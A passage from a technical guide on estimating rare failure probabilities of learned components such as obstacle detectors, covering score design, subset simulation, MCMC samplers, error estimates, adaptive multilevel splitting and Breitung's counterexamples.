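The upper limit applies only when the number of runs is very large. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, studied systems with two degrees of freedom and found that a score other than the committor can make the estimate converge much more slowly than the usual theory predicts. Calculating the committor exactly is also harder than estimating p, as *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) points out. The committor is still a useful guide when choosing between two imperfect scores, since the better score is usually the one that is more informative about the probability of failure from the current state.

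### Scores for three components

For a classifier, the natural score is the margin between the true class and the best wrong one:

g(x) = s_true(x) − max s_j(x), taken over all wrong classes j

Here s is the network's raw output for each class. If the network outputs 7.2 for "pedestrian" and 4.1 for its next choice, "lamp post", the margin is 3.1. The margin reaches zero when the two outputs tie, which is where the answer changes.

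The tester should score images with the network's raw outputs rather than the probabilities it reports, which many testers would use. With two classes, both give the same order in theory, because the difference between the probabilities is tanh(d/2), where d is the difference between the raw outputs. But in single precision, every margin above about 17 rounds to a probability of exactly 1, so a very easy image and a moderately easy one get the same score. The tester should also leave out harmless mistakes. If confusing a van with a lorry has no consequences, including it in the maximum leads the search towards vans and away from pedestrians.

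The margin measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer, not how much the conditions would have to change to make it wrong. A network can be confidently right about one image and confidently wrong about a very similar one, as with the panda that is misclassified as a gibbon. The margin then drops from high to strongly negative over a tiny change in the image. The strongly negative value does no harm, since every failure counts equally, but the high value just before it is a problem because most tests near the failure show no sign of trouble.

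For the obstacle detector, the tester can compute the score from the detector's confidence. The detector passes if it reports the obstacle in at least one frame, so the score has to be the highest confidence in any frame minus the reporting threshold. If the tester used the average confidence instead, a score of zero would not mark the boundary between passing and failing. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the detector has a confidence of 0.8 in one frame and 0.2 in the other nineteen, it passes with a score of 0.3, but its average confidence is 0.23, which would count as a miss.

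The tester should count only the boxes that the detector draws around the real obstacle, whose position the simulator provides. Otherwise, a confident detection of something else, such as the mural that looks like a bus, gives a high score to a test in which the detector missed a pedestrian. Reading the candidate boxes before the detector discards the weak ones also helps, because afterwards a candidate with a confidence of 0.49 looks the same as no candidate at all.

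Confidence is often nearly flat, and a good detector may give 0.99 or more over most of the ODD. The difference between 0.991 and 0.994 may depend on the texture of a coat rather than on fog or sun, in which case the first round keeps a tenth of the tests for an irrelevant reason. If the score is no better than noise, a slightly changed version of one of those tests has only about a 10% chance of scoring within that tenth. In the next round the chance is about 1%, so the method mostly repeats the same few tests and finds almost nothing new.

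Another option is the overlap between the detector's box and the true one, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A common limit is 0.5, so g(x) is the overlap minus 0.5. This suits a requirement on the box's position, but the same pixel error reduces the overlap more for distant obstacles because they appear smaller. A sideways error of 4 pixels leaves an overlap of 0.92 for a nearby obstacle 100 pixels wide and exactly 0.5 for a distant one 12 pixels wide. The search will therefore concentrate on distant obstacles, which is correct if the requirement is an overlap of 0.5 at every distance but misleading if the car only needs to know that something is in the lane.

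A position estimator, such as one that locates a runway from camera images, comes closest to the swaying building, because its error is already a graded quantity. The simplest score is the tolerance minus the error. With more than one direction, the tester should divide by the tolerance first:

g(x) = min over directions i of (1 − |eᵢ|/tᵢ)

where eᵢ is the error in direction i and tᵢ the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 3 metres sideways and 60 metres along the approach. One test has errors of 0.5 and 55 metres, and another has errors of 1 and 10 metres. The smallest remaining margins are 2.5 and 2 metres, so without the division the second test looks closer to failure. With it, the scores are 0.08 and 0.67, and the first test is rightly much closer.

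A score based on the size of the error misleads when large errors have a different cause than small ones. A position estimator may be accurate to half a metre until it mistakes a taxiway for the runway, when the error jumps to 200 metres. A blurred image with an error of 2 metres then ranks as closer to failure than a sharp image with a smaller error, even if the estimator came close to choosing the taxiway in the sharp one. One remedy is to use the estimator's internal scores and measure how far the runway's score exceeds that of the next candidate, as with a classifier's margin.

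### A comparison on cars cutting in

The best evidence on how much the choice of score matters comes from whole driving functions. Engineers already have several threat metrics for these, which measure how close a situation is to a collision. Time headway is the gap to the car ahead divided by one's own speed. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The brake threat number is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the most the brakes can deliver. A value of 0 means there is no threat, and a value above 1 means braking can no longer prevent the collision.

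These metrics can rank the same situations differently. The table compares two, assuming that the car ahead keeps its speed and that the brakes can decelerate the car at 10 m/s².

| | Slower car ahead | Stopped car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the car ahead | 15 m/s | 0 |
| Gap | 20 m | 60 m |
| Time headway | 0.8 s | 2 s |
| Time to collision | 2 s | 2 s |
| Braking needed | 2.5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
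| Brake threat number | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The first situation is more dangerous when measured by headway, the two are equally dangerous by time to collision, and the second is three times worse by the brake threat number.

Åsljung, Zandén and colleagues (2021), in *On Automated Vehicle Collision Risk Estimation using Threat Metrics in Subset Simulation*, tested how much this affects the estimate. They ran subset simulation with each of several common threat metrics on an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, in simulated cut-ins. They then compared each estimated failure rate with a Monte Carlo reference. All the metrics gave estimates fairly close to the reference, and those tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable did a little better.

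In his thesis, Åsljung concludes that the choice of metric is less critical for subset simulation than for extreme value theory, probably because only the order of the scores matters. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2025) cites the same comparison as showing that the choice is "very crucial". The thesis describes the comparison's findings more accurately, but they may not apply to learned components. The metrics compared all use the same few quantities, such as the gap and the two speeds, so they should agree about most cut-ins. A detector's confidence and its overlap may be only weakly related.

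The position of zero had a larger effect. Åsljung found that the usual brake threat number, which assumes that the cars' acceleration stays constant, is very pessimistic in cut-ins. A version calculated afterwards from the cars' actual motion gave only a quarter as many failures. Metrics can also be too optimistic. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) found that time to collision gave false negatives, failing to flag danger, in one cut-in that ended in a crash.

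Threat metrics can also be flat. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), for example, calculates the brake threat number only when the other car is far enough over to be in the way, so a car that almost cuts in gets no value. Gyllenhammar and colleagues combined a version of this number with collision speed because they wanted to estimate injuries, and only about 6% of their random cut-ins had a meaningful value. If they had kept the usual 10%, about four in ten of the tests they continued from would have been chosen arbitrarily, so they doubled the first round to 20,000 tests and kept 5%. They also suggest adding a term for how close a cut-in comes to having a brake threat number, but warn that combining several metrics in one score can guide the search in conflicting directions.

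A cruise control's score measures closeness to a crash, while a detector's measures only closeness to a miss.

### When identical tests give different results

Some simulators add random sensor noise or random behaviour by other drivers, and some components give slightly different outputs each time they run. The same x can then pass once and fail the next time. If the tester controls the randomness, x can include the noise values themselves. Using the simulator's seed (the whole number that starts its random number generator) instead would not work, because even a small change in the seed, such as from 41 to 42, produces unrelated noise.

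If the tester cannot control the noise, each new test can draw fresh noise, as long as the tester keeps each test's original score and never reruns a kept test to replace it. The method then treats the conditions and the unseen noise as a single point and still estimates the probability of a miss over both. Rerunning would invalidate the estimate, because a test that came close to failure through unlucky noise might score much higher the second time. When noise determines most of the outcome, however, two tests with nearly the same x no longer have similar scores, and the search loses its efficiency advantage over random testing.

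Averaging repeated runs instead can change which probability is estimated. Suppose camera noise causes the one miss in a thousand that the detector makes in thick fog. A tester who runs every x a hundred times and scores the average confidence may find no conditions in which the detector fails on average, and would then estimate p as zero instead of 10⁻⁵.

Averaging the probability of failure is safe, however, because p is also the average of q(x), the probability of failure under conditions x:

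p = ∫ q(x) π(x) dx

A crash at a given speed causes a serious injury only some of the time, so Gyllenhammar and colleagues take the probability of injury for each simulated crash from a statistical curve and average these probabilities. They include crashes from every round, not only the last, since even a mild crash adds a little to the total.

### Learning the score from examples

When nobody can write down a good score, the tester can try to learn one. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) estimated the committor from data and used it as the score in adaptive multilevel splitting. This can give more precise results than a score chosen by hand. *SCARCE* applies a similar idea to subset simulation and AI models.

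The method starts with a set of inputs that someone has labelled as passes or failures. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each input into a list of numbers z, and it has to place passes and failures in different regions. A "geometric ruler" then reduces z to a single number that is higher closer to the failures. One of the simplest is

G(z) = (z − o) · (μ_b − μ_g) / |μ_b − μ_g|

where μ_b is the centre of the labelled failures, μ_g the centre of the passes and o a fixed starting point. It measures how far z lies along the line from the passes to the failures. Another ruler measures the distance to the cluster of failures in units of the cluster's own spread. After this, the method is ordinary subset simulation, with each round's threshold set from the ruler's scores, and it stops when the threshold reaches a level chosen to represent failure.

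That level rarely coincides with real failure. Let A be the region above it and T the true failures. An optional calibration step corrects for the difference:

P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of A made up of true failures, and recall is the share of true failures, T, that lie in A. P(A) × precision and P(T) × recall both equal the probability of being in A and failing, so P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall. If P(A) is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, precision is 44% and recall is 80%, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁵.

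The formula is exact, but the precision must be measured on data in which failures are as rare as they are in use. In this example, A contains 80% of the failures and about one in 100,000 of the passes. On a labelled set with equal numbers of failures and passes, A's precision would be 99.999%, and the formula would give 2.25 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the true value.

The main test used images of handwritten digits. The researchers added random disturbances to each image and counted how often the classifier changed its answer. They ran a million disturbances per image to get a reference failure rate. They screened thirteen scoring functions on 50 images, then tried the best five, without calibration, on 100 others. The average failure rate was 0.4026% in the reference and between 0.4016% and 0.4031% with the five scoring functions. A conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.9636%. The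 learned scores' average error per image was about 400 to 500 times smaller than the conventional version's.

This shows that a learned score can work, but it is weak evidence that the method saves tests. A failure rate of 0.4% is not very rare, and crude Monte Carlo can measure it to within 10% in about 25,000 runs. The learned scores used between 660,000 and 715,000 runs per image, only about 30% fewer than the reference. The reference runs also generated the dataset, so the two sides of the comparison may not be fully independent. The conventional version was also a weak baseline. The paper attributes that version's error to a badly set threshold, so the comparison is little guide to how a carefully built margin score would have performed.

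In a second test, on unsafe answers from a language model, a learned score that had done well on the digits gave an estimate of about 0.7 times the reference value. Increasing the sample from 20,000 to 500,000 did not change this, because more tests reduce random error but cannot correct a bad score. Another learned score came within 3% on average. However, when the researchers reused its calibration on a different kind of attack, the estimates fell to between 58% and 81% of the target, and the researchers had to recalculate precision and recall for the new attacks.

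The larger difficulty is that the method needs failures before it can start. Collecting a hundred of the obstacle detector's misses by random testing takes the same ten million tests as measuring p directly. Developers can get failures with fewer tests by using an older version of the detector or searching for difficult conditions, but those failures may differ from the ones that occur in use. The tester can also measure recall only on failures that someone has already found. If none of the labelled misses involves a mural, the calibration will not show that the score ignores murals.

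*SCARCE* also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which holds at whichever round the tester stops. With probability at least 1 − δ,

estimate ≤ P/δ

where P is the true probability of the event that the ruler defines. With δ = 0.05, the estimate is at most twenty times too high. The paper's appendix concludes that the reported probability is "a statistically valid upper bound", but that does not follow. Rearranged, the inequality reads P ≥ δ × estimate, which is a lower bound on the true probability. If the estimate is 10⁻⁵, the tester can say with 95% confidence that P is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, and nothing about how large it might be.

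A safety claim needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true value, whereas this guarantee limits how far it can rise above it. A run that finds no failures and reports zero satisfies the guarantee however often the component actually fails. The proof also assumes that each round's estimate is, on average, no higher than the true value, a condition that a method that always underestimates would meet.

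## Running subset simulation step by step

Once the tester has a distribution over the conditions and a score for each test, the rest of the work is mostly mechanical.

### A product of larger probabilities

Let F be the failure region, where the score g is zero or below. Take a series of falling thresholds c₁ > c₂ > … > c_m, all above zero, and let F_j be the set of conditions in which the score is at most c_j. Each set contains the next, and all of them contain F. The conditional probability P(F₂ | F₁) is then P(F₂)/P(F₁), and in the following product everything cancels except P(F):

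P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_m)

The equation is exact for any choice of thresholds. Zuev illustrates it with coin tosses. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1,024, and estimating it by waiting for such runs takes a long time. But it is also the product of ten factors of one half, and a few hundred tosses are enough to estimate a probability of one half.

The thresholds should make every factor reasonably large. The tester doesn't know in advance which scores will do this, so the algorithm picks them from the test results as it runs. It also needs tests that follow the operational profile restricted to F₁, then to F₂, and so on. Drawing random tests and discarding those outside the set would work for F₁, but for a set with a probability of 0.0001, it would discard 9,999 of every 10,000 tests on average. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this waste by making small random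 changes to tests already in the set.

### The algorithm

The tester chooses the number of tests in each round, N, and the share of tests to keep, called the level probability p₀, which is usually 0.1. The algorithm randomly changes the standard normal variables u, not the raw conditions.

1. Draw N tests at random from the operational profile, run the component on each and record the scores.
2. Sort the tests by score, lowest first.
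3. If at least p₀N of them are failures, go to step 6.
4. Otherwise, set the next threshold halfway between the score of test number p₀N and the score of the test after it. Keep the p₀N tests below the threshold and discard the rest.
5. Use each kept test as the start of a chain of 1/p₀ − 1 new tests. Each new test is a random change to the one before it. If its score is above the threshold, reject it and record the previous test again. The kept tests and the chains make up a new set of N. Return to step 2.
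6. Estimate the failure probability as p₀ᵐ × N_F/N, where m is the number of thresholds and N_F is the number of failures in the final set.

With N = 1,000 and p₀ = 0.1, the algorithm keeps 100 tests and generates nine new tests from each. The kept tests already have scores, so every round after the first requires 900 runs of the component. Šehić and Karamehmedović (2020) give the total number of runs as N + m(1 − p₀)N, where m is the number of rounds after the first, in *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations*.

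The tester must keep the repeated tests in step 5, even though they look redundant. When a chain rejects many moves, most conditions near its current one lie outside the set, and the repeats give the current condition its proper weight.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector's performance depends on only two conditions, fog and glare, both already translated into standard normal variables u₁ and u₂. High values mean thick fog and strong glare. Let the severity be s = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and the score be

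g(u) = 4 − (u₁ + u₂)/√2

The detector therefore fails when the severity reaches 4. No real detector follows such a simple formula, but this one has an exact failure probability to compare with the estimate. The severity is a standard normal variable, so that probability is 1 − Φ(4) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about one test in 31,600.

The table shows an ideal run with N = 1,000 and p₀ = 0.1, in which every threshold falls exactly where it should.

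| Round | Severity of the tests | Probability of that set | New tests | Expected failures among the 1,000 | Next threshold on severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.28 |
| 2 | above 1.28 | 0.1 | 900 | 0.3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | above 2.33 | 0.01 | 900 | 3 | 3.09 |
| 4 | above 3.09 | 0.001 | 900 | 32 | 3.72 |
| 5 | above 3.72 | 0.0001 | 900 | 317 | none needed |

The fourth round produces about 32 failures, fewer than the 100 required, so the algorithm sets one more threshold. In the fifth round, 317 of the 1,000 tests fail, and the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The run takes 4,600 tests in total. With the same number of tests, crude Monte Carlo would have an 86% chance of finding no failures.

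In a real run, the thresholds are estimated from a limited number of tests, so they differ from their ideal values. The algorithm still counts each one as a factor of exactly 0.1, and the error shows up in the last factor, the fraction of final tests that fail. If the fourth threshold is 3.65 instead of 3.72, the true probability of exceeding it is 1.31 × 10⁻⁴, not 10⁻⁴. Only about 24% of the final tests then fail, and the estimate is 0.24 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter too low.

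Zuev ran nearly the same problem with a much rarer failure, u₁ + u₂ > 9, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. One run of 9,100 tests gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is 58% too high, but crude Monte Carlo would need tens of billions of tests to do as well.

### Making new tests from old ones

The new tests in step 5 have to follow the operational profile within the current set. If they were concentrated in the set's most extreme region, too many would cross the next threshold and the estimate would be too high.

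The Metropolis algorithm, the oldest MCMC method, samples from the correct distribution by rejecting some proposed moves. From the current point u, it proposes a random nearby point v and accepts it with probability min(1, φ(v)/φ(u)), where φ is the density of the profile. It therefore always accepts moves towards more common conditions but only sometimes accepts moves towards rarer ones. In subset simulation, the algorithm also rejects any v outside the current set.

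To see why this works, take two points a and b inside the set. If the tests follow the profile, moves from a to b occur at a rate proportional to

φ(a) × min(1, φ(b)/φ(a)) = min(φ(a), φ(b))

Swapping a and b gives the same result, so moves from a to b are as frequent as moves from b to a, and the distribution doesn't change. The kept tests already follow the right distribution, so the chains don't need the warm-up period that most other uses of MCMC require.

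The plain Metropolis algorithm stalls when a test has many variables, and a realistic detector test could easily have 100, covering textures, clothing and camera noise. The squares of 100 standard normal variables typically add up to about 100. A step with a standard deviation of 1 in every variable raises that sum to about 200. The density then falls by a factor of e⁵⁰, so the algorithm accepts such a move with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². Some steps reduce the density less, which raises the average acceptance rate. *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* (Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues, 2015) derives a formula for that average, which gives about one in a million from such a starting point, so the chain would keep repeating its first test.

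Shorter steps help, but they still leave the samples in a chain far from independent. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) cites a classic result that the best step for n variables is about 2.4/√n, at which the algorithm accepts roughly 23% of moves. For 100 variables, that is a step of 0.24 in each. About 300 such steps are worth one independent draw, according to the efficiency figure that Papaioannou and colleagues quote, but the chains in subset simulation have only nine steps.

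When Au and Beck introduced subset simulation, they solved this problem with what is now called the modified Metropolis algorithm. It accepts or rejects the proposed change to each variable separately, which works only because the variables in u are independent. If a variable is at 1.5 and the proposal is 2.0, the density ratio is e^(−0.875) = 0.42, so the variable moves with a probability of 42% and otherwise keeps its old value. After this has been done for every variable, the tester runs the component once on the combined proposal and accepts or rejects it by its score. With steps of standard deviation 1, about 70% of the proposals for single variables are accepted, so about 70 of the 100 variables change in each combined proposal.

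Papaioannou and colleagues found a simpler way. Because the variables are normal, the algorithm can draw a new value directly:

vᵢ = r uᵢ + √(1 − r²) εᵢ

Here εᵢ is a fresh standard normal number, and r, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains. If uᵢ has a variance of 1, then vᵢ has a variance of r² + (1 − r²) = 1, so it is standard normal too. This stage has no accept-or-reject step, and the only remaining check is whether the new test's score is below the threshold. This method is called conditional sampling.

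The severity in the worked example changes by the same formula, so we can calculate its acceptance rate. With r = 0.8, the average severity past the first threshold is 1.76, and a change from there stays above the threshold of 1.28 about 58% of the time. Past the fourth threshold, the average severity is 3.96, and a change from there stays above the threshold of 3.72 only 18% of the time. A step that suits the early rounds is too long for the later ones because the set of tests past the threshold shrinks.

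An adaptive version of conditional sampling corrects for this. It runs the chains in batches, for example ten at a time. After each batch, it shortens the steps if it accepted fewer than 44% of the moves and lengthens them if it accepted more. At the fourth threshold of the example, this gives an r of about 0.92. The batches must take the kept tests in random order, or the estimate can become biased.

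The adaptive version can also give each variable its own step size. Suppose the kept tests all have thick fog but show clothing of every colour. Fog evidently matters and colour does not, so the algorithm changes the fog only slightly each time and picks a colour that depends little on the previous one.

Papaioannou and colleagues compared the samplers on four mathematical problems, with 500 runs per setting. With more than about five variables, plain conditional sampling was roughly as accurate as the modified Metropolis algorithm. The adaptive version was more accurate than both, particularly for the smallest failure probabilities. All four problems have smooth scores, so the comparison is less informative about a detector whose confidence jumps. The researchers also tested an earlier proposal to repeat the first stage of the plain Metropolis algorithm until a move succeeds. This repetition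 distorts the distribution and biased the estimates, and the bias grew with more variables and rarer failures.

### How large the random error is

The estimate's coefficient of variation δ, its typical relative error, is approximately given by

δ² ≈ Σⱼ (1 − Pⱼ)/(N Pⱼ) × (1 + γⱼ)

where Pⱼ is the conditional probability in round j. Without the last bracket, each term would be the crude Monte Carlo formula applied to one factor of the product. The bracket corrects for the fact that tests in the same chain resemble one another. The chain-correlation factor is

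γⱼ = 2 Σₖ (1 − k p₀) ρⱼ(k), for k from 1 to 1/p₀ − 1

Here ρⱼ(k) is the correlation between whether one test passes the next threshold and whether the test k steps later in the same chain does. The tester can calculate it from the run. In the first round the tests are independent and γ is zero. If all ten tests in a chain always passed or missed the threshold together, every ρ would be 1 and γ would be 9, so a thousand tests would give only as much information as the hundred they started from.

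Suppose γ is 2 in the four MCMC rounds of the worked example, so that 1,000 tests give about as much information as 333 independent ones. The initial round of independent tests contributes 0.009 to δ², the next three rounds contribute 0.027 each, and the last contributes 0.0065 because its probability, 0.317, is easier to measure. The total is 0.0965, which makes δ about 31%. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 330,000 tests to reach the same δ, roughly 70 times the 4,600 that subset simulation uses.

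A γ of 2 may be slightly optimistic. Zuev and colleagues measured a coefficient of variation of 28% over 50 runs of a linear problem with 1,000 variables, a failure probability of 10⁻³ and 1,000 tests per round. The formula above then gives a γ of about 3. In the worked example, a γ of 3 would raise the error to 35% and reduce the saving to a factor of about 55. The formula also treats the rounds as independent, although each round starts from tests produced by the previous one. Papaioannou and colleagues warn that the formula underestimates the true error in most cases.

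An error of 31% is small enough to distinguish 3 × 10⁻⁵ from 3 × 10⁻⁴ but not from 4 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing it to 10% takes about 9,600 tests per round, or 44,000 in all, while crude Monte Carlo would need 3.2 million.

### Choosing N, p₀ and the step

Choosing N, the number of tests per round, is mainly a trade-off between the amount of testing and random error. The error falls with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many tests. A small N also means that each round starts from only a few tests. With N = 100 there are ten, and if none of them has low sun, the run may never find the failures that low sun causes.

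A lower p₀ means fewer rounds, but each round then has to measure a smaller probability. A very low p₀ leaves no intermediate rounds at all, and the method becomes crude Monte Carlo. For a fixed total number of tests, Zuev and colleagues show that δ² is proportional to

(1 − p₀)/(p₀ (ln p₀)²)

if γ does not depend on p₀. The minimum is near 0.2. Compared with that, the error is about 5% larger at 0.1, 2% larger at 0.3, 16% larger at 0.5 and 74% larger at 0.01. Anything between 0.1 and 0.3 is therefore fine, and fine-tuning p₀ is not worth the effort.

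The choice also affects how long a run takes on many machines. The tests within a chain have to run one after another, but separate chains can run at the same time. With N = 1,000 and p₀ = 0.1, a hundred machines can each work on one chain. If a test takes ten seconds, the 4,600 tests take about eight minutes. More machines would speed up only the first round, unless the tester also increased N.

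The step size needs more attention than p₀. Steps that are too long are often rejected, so the chain repeats itself, while steps that are too short are usually accepted but produce tests that are nearly copies of the old ones. At the fourth threshold of the worked example, r = 0.99 gives an acceptance rate of about 78% even though the tests barely change, so a high acceptance rate is not a sign of a good run. Zuev and colleagues recommend a rate between 30% and 50%. If the tester cannot reach that range, they recommend steps that are too long rather than too short. In their two test problems, at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the best step size reduced the error by about a fifth compared with a fixed step of 1. Achieving the same reduction with the fixed step would take over 50% more tests.

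### A curve and a set of failures

A run also estimates the probability of scoring at or below any level above zero, because each threshold comes with its own probability. In the worked example, the score is at most 2.72 with a probability of 0.1, at most 1.67 with 0.01, at most 0.91 with 0.001 and at most 0.28 with 0.0001. The sorted tests in each round give the probabilities between these thresholds. Zuev plots such a curve for a linear problem with 1,000 variables. Averaged over 100 runs, it almost exactly matches the true curve, even at probabilities below 10⁻⁵, where crude Monte Carlo with the same number of tests becomes unreliable.

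The tester can use the curve to predict how changing the obstacle detector's reporting threshold would affect the probability of a miss. Each score is the detector's confidence minus the threshold, so if the car's designers raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 to get fewer false alarms, every score would fall by 0.1. The new probability of a miss would be the height of the existing curve at a score of 0.1, and the tester wouldn't have to rerun anything. Lowering the threshold is harder to assess because the curve below zero depends only on the failures in the last round, and there are soon none left at lower scores.

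The final round also leaves a set of failing conditions, 317 of them in the ideal run. They follow the operational profile within the failure region, so the combinations that cause the most failures in use appear most often. A search for the worst possible case would not show this. In the worked example, fog and glare both average about 3.0 among the failures, and fewer than 1% of the failures have either value below 1. An engineer who saw this without knowing the formula could conclude that the detector fails when thick fog and strong glare coincide, and that neither alone is much of a danger. (Fog alone, with average glare, would have to reach 5.66, which happens less than once in 100 million tests.)

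The 317 failures are not independent, however, because they come from at most 100 chains, and many are repeats or slight variations of one another. Before concluding that a street or coat is a particular problem, the engineer should check how many separate chains it appears in, though even separate chains may share an ancestor from an earlier round.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting comes from probability theory. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea of nested thresholds back to multilevel splitting, a much older technique for random processes that unfold over time. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes the original form, in which the thresholds are fixed in advance. When a simulated run first reaches a threshold, it splits into several copies that continue independently.

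Here the simulator restarts a test partway through instead of changing the conditions of a finished one. In a cut-in, for example, it saves its state when the gap between the cars first falls to 10 metres, then restarts several times from that state with different random behaviour by the other driver.

The adaptive version chooses the thresholds during the run, as subset simulation does. Gozzo (2025), in *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, applies it to financial options that pay out only in rare market conditions. It starts with N complete runs and scores each by the closest it ever came to the rare event. It then repeats these steps:

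1. Remove the K runs that stayed furthest from the event, and set the threshold at the best score among them.
2. For each removed run, pick a surviving run at random and copy it up to the moment when it first reached the threshold.
3. Simulate the rest of the copy with fresh randomness.
4. Multiply a running weight, which starts at 1, by (N − K)/N.

The algorithm stops when the threshold reaches the level of the rare event. The estimate is the weight times the share of the final runs in which the event occurs. With N = 1,000 and K = 900, each round multiplies the weight by 0.1, as in subset simulation with p₀ = 0.1. Gozzo suggests replacing no more than half the runs at a time, so that the remaining ones stay varied.

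When K is 1, its smallest possible value, the algorithm replaces only the worst run at each step, and after J replacements the weight is (1 − 1/N)ᴶ. Reaching 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ with N = 1,000 takes about 10,400 replacements. With the best possible score, Gozzo's variance bound for this variant gives an error of about 10% for 11,400 runs in total. Subset simulation would need about 17,000 runs for the same error, even if all the runs in its chains were independent.

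Replacing one run at a time therefore makes better use of each simulation, but it is slow because each replacement has to wait for the previous one. At ten seconds each, 10,400 replacements take 29 hours, no matter how many machines are available. Subset simulation could run its 17,000 tests on a hundred machines in about half an hour.

Subset simulation is a more natural choice than splitting for the obstacle detector. Fog, distance and sun angle are fixed from the start of its one-second test, so a copy of the run made halfway through would differ only in camera noise. Splitting suits tests in which chance events during the run, such as the movements of other drivers, decide the outcome. It also requires a simulator that can save and restore its state.

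The two methods also differ in whether they are unbiased, that is, whether their estimates would average to the true probability over many runs.

| Version | Unbiased? |
|---|---|
| Splitting with thresholds fixed in advance | Yes |
| Adaptive splitting, one run replaced at a time | Yes |
| Adaptive splitting, K runs replaced at a time | Yes, if the choice of runs to copy is random |
| Subset simulation with thresholds taken from the tests | No, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N |

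For splitting with fixed thresholds, *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* cites a proof that the estimate is unbiased. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* gives the same result for adaptive splitting with one replacement at a time. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove it for any number K of replacements at a time, but assume that every replacement is an exact independent draw from beyond the threshold. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) covers a wider family of algorithms. Gozzo adds that the result holds for any admissible score, even a poor one, but that a fixed rule for choosing which runs to remove or copy would introduce a bias.

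Subset simulation is slightly biased because it uses the same tests to set a threshold and to start the next round. Papaioannou and colleagues consider the bias negligible next to the random error. With N = 1,000, a tester who makes a single run can ignore the bias.

The bias matters more to a tester who averages many small runs, such as one on each of a hundred machines. Averaging reduces the random error but not the bias, so a hundred runs with N = 100 can be worse than one run with N = 10,000. An unbiased version of splitting avoids this problem, and averaging its runs across machines makes up for much of the slowness of replacing one simulation at a time. A single run can still mislead. If a poor score makes most runs miss half the failures and a few greatly overestimate their probability, the average is correct, but a tester who makes only one run will probably get an estimate that is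 too low.

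## Checking the estimate for error and for missed failures

Suppose a run of subset simulation estimates that the obstacle detector misses one obstacle in a million. This estimate varies randomly from run to run. It may also be biased, so that even the average of many runs is slightly off. Or the run may never have entered a region where the detector fails, so the estimate omits every failure there. Repeating the run reliably reveals the random variation, but it reveals bias only if the tester also changes the size of the runs, and a missed region only if at least one run finds it.

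### Scatter and bias

The standard deviation of ten estimates, divided by their mean, measures the scatter directly. This is safer than relying on the variance formula, which tends to give too low a value. Rashki, Faes and colleagues (2025) also find this in *Asymptotic subset simulation*.

Repeated runs give a lopsided spread of estimates. Breitung made 500 runs on a simple problem and found that the estimates did not follow a bell curve, though their logarithms nearly did. The tester should therefore calculate the confidence interval from the logarithms, which means dividing and multiplying the estimate by the same factor. With a coefficient of variation of 31%, as in the worked example with fog and glare, the factor for 95% confidence is about 1.8, so an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ has an interval from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁵.

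Breitung objected that the bias from correlated chains and from thresholds taken from the tests might build up from round to round, and that nobody had made enough runs to find out. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, have since made 10,000 runs at each of several numbers of tests per round, on a problem with a failure probability of about 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. The estimates averaged 1.52 × 10⁻⁶ with 500 tests per round and 1.38 × 10⁻⁶ with 4,000. The reference value itself has an error of about 9%, but the average falls as the runs get larger, which is a sign of bias. At 500 tests per round the bias is about 14%, which is small compared with the coefficient of variation of 276%. A tester can check for bias the same way, by comparing the average of many small runs with the average of a few large ones.

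### Breitung's counterexamples

Missed regions can cause much larger errors. Breitung, who published his counterexamples in a journal in 2019, constructed scores that lead the search towards one failure region when most of the failures are in another. The simplest uses two independent standard normal variables:

g(u₁, u₂) = the smaller of g₁ and g₂

g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1 u₁ if u₁ ≤ 3.5, and 4 − u₁ if u₁ > 3.5

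g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ if u₂ ≤ 2, and 0.5 − 0.1 u₂ if u₂ > 2

The system fails when u₁ reaches 4, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or when u₂ reaches 5, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. For a detector, u₁ could be glare that has little effect on the score until it is extreme, and u₂ could be fog that lowers the score quickly at first and then slowly. Glare then causes 99% of the failures.

The table shows where the thresholds fall in an ideal run that keeps a tenth of the tests each time.

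| Threshold on the score | Glare needed | Fog needed | Probability of that much glare | Probability of that much fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.685 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 4.9 × 10⁻² | 5.3 × 10⁻² |
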